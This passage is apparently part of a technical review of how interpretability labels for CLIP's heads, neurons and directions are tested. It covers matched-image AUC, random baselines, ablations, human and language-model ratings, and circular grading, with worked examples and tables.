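$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{matched}}=\frac{1}{\sum_g n_g m_g}\sum_g\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{m_g}\Big(\mathbb{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}[s_i=s_j]\Big)$$

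Here $s_i$ is the score of an image with the concept, and $s_j$ the score of one without it. Suppose a user tests "leash" on eight pictures of dogs:

| Context | Scores with a leash | Scores without a leash | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.27, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sofa | 0.18 | 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.50 |
| All images together | 0.27, 0.25, 0.23, 0.18 | 0.25, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.75 |

Within each context, the score is no better than guessing. The ordinary AUC is 0.75 only because most of the leashes are in the park.

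A real test needs many more images, because even a useless score's AUC varies around 0.5. In a single context with $n$ images of one kind and $m$ of the other, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(n+m+1)/(12nm)}$, which is about 0.06 with 50 images of each kind and 0.03 with 200. The user should also run the same test with the names of the contexts and a few unrelated words. If "park" separates the matched images as well as "leash" does, the images still differ in something besides the leash, or the label isn't specific.

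Some concepts have no natural match. Every zebra has stripes, for example, so the user can't compare photos of zebras with and without them. The user can instead test the word on other objects, or edit the stripes out of the pictures and check that the editing itself doesn't change the score. If the AUC on matched images stays near 0.5, the user can rename the label after the context the score tracks, or train a new direction on the labelled images and test it on held-out ones.

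## Testing whether a decomposition is faithful and complete

A decomposition can leave out most of the embedding even when a label passes a test with matched images, or have misleading labels even when it captures nearly the whole embedding. Four claims about a decomposition are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The parts add up to the vector | Add the parts and compare the sum with the model's own embedding | The parts may have no meaning |
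| The words rebuild the parts | Measure cosine similarity or explained variance for a fixed number of words, and compare with random words | The words may be poor names, and the remainder may matter |
| The rebuilt vector behaves like the original | Swap it in and compare predictions image by image, on several tasks | Other tasks may need what is missing |
| The words describe what the parts do | Use the words to predict how a part responds to new images and which tasks suffer without it | The part may also do other things |

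Summing exactly to the original vector is the weakest of these properties, because any vector can be split exactly in infinitely many ways. For example, (3, 1) equals (1, 1) + (2, 0) and also (100, 0) + (−97, 1). Accurate reconstruction doesn't single out one decomposition either. Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different learned dictionaries can reconstruct the same embeddings equally well.

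### Why accuracy alone is weak evidence

Suppose the text embedding is (1, 0, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1, 0) for "cat", and an image has the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8). The image scores 0.6 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". If a decomposition keeps only (0.6, 0, 0), both scores stay the same and the image is still classified as "dog". But the shortened vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the original and has lost 64% of its squared length.

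Adding a third class would reveal the loss. If "beach" has the embedding (0, 0, 1), the original image scores 0.8 for it, so CLIP predicts "beach". But the shortened vector scores 0 for "beach", so CLIP still predicts "dog".

A reconstruction can also match the original's accuracy while making different mistakes. With TextSpan's reconstruction, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%, which could mean that anywhere from 2.5% to 52% of the predictions changed. The upper limit applies if the original and the reconstruction never misclassify the same image. Counting the changed predictions avoids this uncertainty.

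Ozdemir and colleagues explain CLIP's zero-shot decisions with learned concept directions. To test their method, they removed the most influential concepts for images from 100 ImageNet classes and counted how many predictions changed. Removing one concept changed 5.9% of the predictions, and removing three, five and ten changed 9.9%, 13.2% and 16.9%. They conclude that the directions play a causal role in CLIP's similarity scores. But about 83% of the predictions stayed the same without the ten most influential concepts, so those ten are far from a complete explanation of most decisions. Removing ten random concepts would show how much of the 16.9% depends on choosing the most influential ones.

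Some tasks are too easy to reveal missing information. Bhalla and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP's original embeddings of the MIT States photographs, then tested it on SpLiCE's reconstructions. Accuracy was 88.3% with both the original embeddings and reconstructions from about four words per image. If four words work as well as the whole embedding, the task can't show whether a longer list is complete.

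### Comparing with meaningless decompositions

A decomposition's score is informative only when compared with the score of a decomposition that should fail. The table shows how the four main labelling methods performed on six controls. "Passed" means that the method beat the random version or its result still held after the change.

| Control | TextSpan (heads) | Second-order labels (neurons) | SpLiCE (whole embeddings) | SITH (directions in heads) |
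|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors instead of texts | Passed for accuracy | Not reported | Passed for accuracy, often failed for cosine | Not reported |
| Random texts from the same pool | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Other datasets or tasks | Edit passed on Waterbirds, failed on CounterAnimal | Passed on ImageNet-R, for the effects but not the texts | Passed on some datasets, failed on others | Passed on cars, flowers and pets, for the last layer |
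| Different description pool | Accuracy fell with common words | Passed with many texts per neuron | Passed with MSCOCO words, failed with concepts from a language model | Reconstruction got worse with smaller pools |
| Repeated runs | Not reported | Clear result for dog → deer, uncertain for bird → frog | Passed for trained classifiers | Not reported |
| Random parts removed or selected | Passed | Passed | Not reported | Passed |

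**Random vectors** give a baseline for how much a set of directions of the same size would capture by chance. On average, $m$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space capture a share $m/d$ of a vector's squared length, if the weights can be negative. In a head's 64-dimensional output space, 60 random directions capture 94%. In ViT-B/32's 512-dimensional space, 32 random directions capture 6%, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.25 between the vector and its projection.

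The same number of directions captures less in a larger space. This may partly explain why, with the same number of concepts, Zhao and colleagues got lower cosine similarities for ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions, than for ViT-B/32. A reconstruction score should always come with the number of directions and the number of dimensions in the space.

Bhalla and colleagues compared SpLiCE's vocabulary with a harder baseline, a dictionary of the same size learned from MSCOCO images. SpLiCE's words were better for matching images with captions when each image was described with only a few entries. With more than 30 entries per image, the learned dictionary was slightly better for finding images from text.

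Random texts are a stricter baseline than random vectors because they share the general structure of CLIP's text embeddings. The test would replace the five texts chosen for a head with five random ones from the same pool. If accuracy stayed the same, the choice of texts would have added nothing. This could plausibly happen, since Roth and colleagues found that random words improved zero-shot classification as much as real visual features did.

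Testing on **new images** helps catch labels that fit only one set of images. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) recommend testing labels on different images from the ones that produced them. In their 2023 study of heads, Gandelsman and colleagues used the same ImageNet images to compute the averages and to measure accuracy. In their 2024 study of neurons, they used separate sets. They also repeated the 2024 ablations on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and found the same pattern.

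Changing the pool of candidate texts can change a method's accuracy, its labels or both. Published comparisons mostly measure accuracy or reconstruction, but users also need to know whether the labels keep their meaning. If a head's texts describe colours with one pool and materials with another, users have no reason to trust either label, even if both sets of texts preserve accuracy.

Repeated runs matter most for methods that start from random values, such as sparse autoencoders. SpLiCE solves a problem whose best solution doesn't depend on a random start. Bhalla and colleagues got about the same accuracy and cosine similarity with two different solvers, but this doesn't show that the solvers return the same words.

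Changing the images or the model is a more useful test for methods without a random start. Gentile and colleagues applied SITH to several CLIP models and found a head for colours in ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14. They also found heads for numbers, locations and materials in MobileCLIP, which has a different architecture. These are selected examples, but they make it less likely that such heads are an accident of one training run.

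**Random ablations** show how much removing any part helps or hurts, and without them even a large change is hard to interpret. The random parts should match the labelled ones in number and layer, and preferably in the size of their contributions. In a Waterbirds experiment with SpLiCE, for example, Bhalla and colleagues removed words such as "bamboo", "hiking" and "forest". A trained classifier's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds on land backgrounds and fell by one point for landbirds on land backgrounds. Removing random words with the same total weight would show how much of the 12-point gain depends on the chosen words.

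### Direct contributions and the whole network

An edit to direct contributions changes the final sum and leaves all later computation as it was. It therefore doesn't show what the network would do without the part. Let $z$ be the original embedding, $z_{-h}$ the embedding after running the network without head $h$, and $c_h$ the head's direct contribution. Apart from the final normalization,

$$z-z_{-h}=c_h+\sum_{j\ \text{after}\ h}\big(c_j-c_j^{-h}\big)$$

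where $c_j$ is the contribution of a later part and $c_j^{-h}$ its contribution when head $h$ is missing. A direct edit measures only $c_h$.

Suppose a head adds 0.03 to the score for "dog", and a later head adds another 0.02 in response to the first head's output. Subtracting the first head's contribution lowers the score by 0.03, but running the network without that head lowers it by 0.05. With self-repair, where later components compensate for the missing head, running the network without it lowers the score by less than 0.03.

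The studies of CLIP use both kinds of edit. In the 2023 Waterbirds experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the heads' direct contributions. SITH's edits change the head's weights, which also affects the later layers. These edits also change the head's output to the patch tokens, which later heads can take as input.

The difference between the two kinds of edit is small for heads in the last layer, where only one MLP follows and the model discards the patch tokens. The edits can give quite different results in layer 20 of ViT-L/14, where three more layers of attention follow.

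A direct edit can still be a valid way to build a better classifier, for example if the edited embeddings classify birds more accurately. But that improvement doesn't measure how much the unedited network depends on the head.

### Ratings by people and language models

Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study to test whether people would understand the words, which tests of reconstruction and accuracy don't show. They showed people 20 random ImageNet images that the model had classified correctly, with explanations from two methods at a time, each listing the six most important concepts. Participants rated the concepts from 1 to 5 on relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness.

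In a user study, people compared SpLiCE's concepts with those from LF-CBM and IP-OMP, two methods that classify images through named concepts. They rated SpLiCE's concepts significantly higher for relevance to the image and for informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01. A figure caption also describes SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the prediction, but the text doesn't report that this difference was significant. The study description doesn't include the number of participants.

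People who rate how well a list of concepts fits an image can see the image but not whether CLIP's embedding contains those concepts. A captioning program that had never processed the embedding could therefore get high ratings too. A faithful list can even get lower ratings than an unfaithful one. For example, SpLiCE's list for the "kimono" class includes "doll", which reveals something about CLIP, but a participant would probably mark it as a mistake.

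Gentile and colleagues used language models as judges. GPT-5-mini read each direction's concepts and weights and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the concepts shared a theme. A list that included "vintage toaster" and "hiking trail" would get a 1. COMP's lists are highly coherent partly because the method gives a bonus for similar concepts. The judge was also given only text, so it would rate five names for red highly even if the direction they labeled represented bicycles.

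Low coherence doesn't prove that a label is wrong either. In ViT-H/14, one writing direction has the concepts "csps", "say so", "sds" and "stps". Gentile and colleagues summarize this list as the letter S, and the other directions in the same head also seem to concern letters. A judge looking for a common meaning could easily miss the spelling pattern and rate the list as incoherent.

To check the labels against images, Gentile and colleagues gave a vision-language model each direction's concepts and the four CC12M images that best matched that direction. The model rated how well the concepts and images agreed as 0, 1 or 2. SITH scored high in all four late layers, especially the last. TextSpan scored lower even when its labels came from ConceptNet, so the smaller size of its usual pool can't be the only reason.

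However, the comparison changes both the labelling algorithm and the size of the labelled part. A single direction usually has a narrower role than a whole head, so it is easier to describe with a short list. Applying both algorithms to the same directions would separate the two effects.

The rating scale is also lenient. The prompt instructs the judge to "be imaginative", to accept symbolic and metaphorical connections, and to give the top score if just two of the four images show the same listed concept. Scoring each list against another direction's images would show how much of the score comes from this leniency. If correct pairs averaged 1.6 and shuffled pairs 1.4, for instance, the labels would account for only 0.2 points.

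### Testing more than the best-matching images

Ratings of the best-matching images can't show whether a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues demonstrate this in their audit of 18 measures for testing text labels. Their example is a unit that is active for pets, tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Active images that show the concept | Images of the concept that activate the unit | Intersection over union |
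|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a component is active on images of pets. A judge who sees only those images would find the label "animal" just as good as "pet", while one who sees only images of the labeled concept would also accept "dog". Intersection over union penalizes both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow.

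Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks for any measure. One randomly removes half of the concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, and the other adds extra labels, making it too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Judging only the most active images failed, as did AUC.

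The AUC result shows a limit of the matched-image test. Suppose a unit is equally active on 100 pictures of dogs among 10,000 images and inactive on the rest, and 50 of the dogs are poodles. The label "dog" has an AUC of 1, but the label "poodle" still has an AUC of 0.997, because each poodle outranks all 9,900 images without dogs. The intersection over union for "poodle" is only 0.5. AUC can therefore detect a label that is unrelated to a unit, but it is poor at detecting one that is too narrow.

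The audit covers units with one number per image, so it excludes whole attention heads. But a direction inside a head does have such a number. With $c_k$ for the head's contribution to image $k$, $\bar c$ for the average contribution and $r$ for the labelled direction, a user can compute

$$x_k=\langle c_k-\bar c,\;r\rangle$$

and correlate it with human labels for whether each image shows the concept. The images should be a representative sample and include many without the concept.

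Even a high correlation describes only what the direction responds to, so the test needs an ablation alongside it.

### When CLIP grades its own labels

A test is circular if it uses CLIP both to choose the labels and to grade them. SpLiCE's measure of semantic relevance is an example, because CLIP embeds both the words on the list and the words in the human captions. If CLIP places "doll" close to "kimono", then "doll" scores as nearly correct for a picture of a woman in a kimono. The measure therefore can't detect an association that CLIP has learned, though a separate text encoder or a human reader could.

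Zero-shot accuracy is also partly circular, because the same text encoder embeds both the description pool and the class names. The class scores depend only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the span of the class embeddings. Words with embeddings close to those of the class names preserve this part well, even if they describe the rest of the image badly. This gives texts an advantage over random vectors in accuracy but not necessarily in cosine similarity, the pattern Bhalla and colleagues found.

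A classifier trained on labelled images doesn't need embeddings of class names, so it avoids this problem. Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE's word dictionary also outperforms the other dictionaries when classifiers are trained this way, so the shared text encoder probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of words.

Using CLIP to decide which test images contain a concept would make the test circular again. Kazmierczak and colleagues found nearly the same CLIP scores for images with and without a given part, so a CLIP-based grader might accept "beak" as the label for a unit that responds to birds in general. A similar problem can arise if the same language model is used to generate the candidate texts, name the heads and grade the names.

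Retrieving images with CLIP and having people look at them is less circular, because people make the final judgment rather than the model. The Waterbirds edits can also be checked against a standard outside the model, since people identified the birds.

Rocchi and colleagues suggest using human-labeled concepts as a partial reference for learned dictionaries. The reference is partial because people label only a small share of what a model may represent, so a direction that matches no labeled concept can still be meaningful. They also warn that even random dictionaries can get scores similar to those of learned ones on automatic measures of interpretability.

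When the evidence can't separate correlated concepts, labeling a unit with just one of them overstates what is known. *CHOQOLATE* instead displays each of its internal units as a cloud of correlated words. If a unit might respond to beaks, feathers or whole birds, a cloud with all three words gives the user a better idea of what still needs testing.
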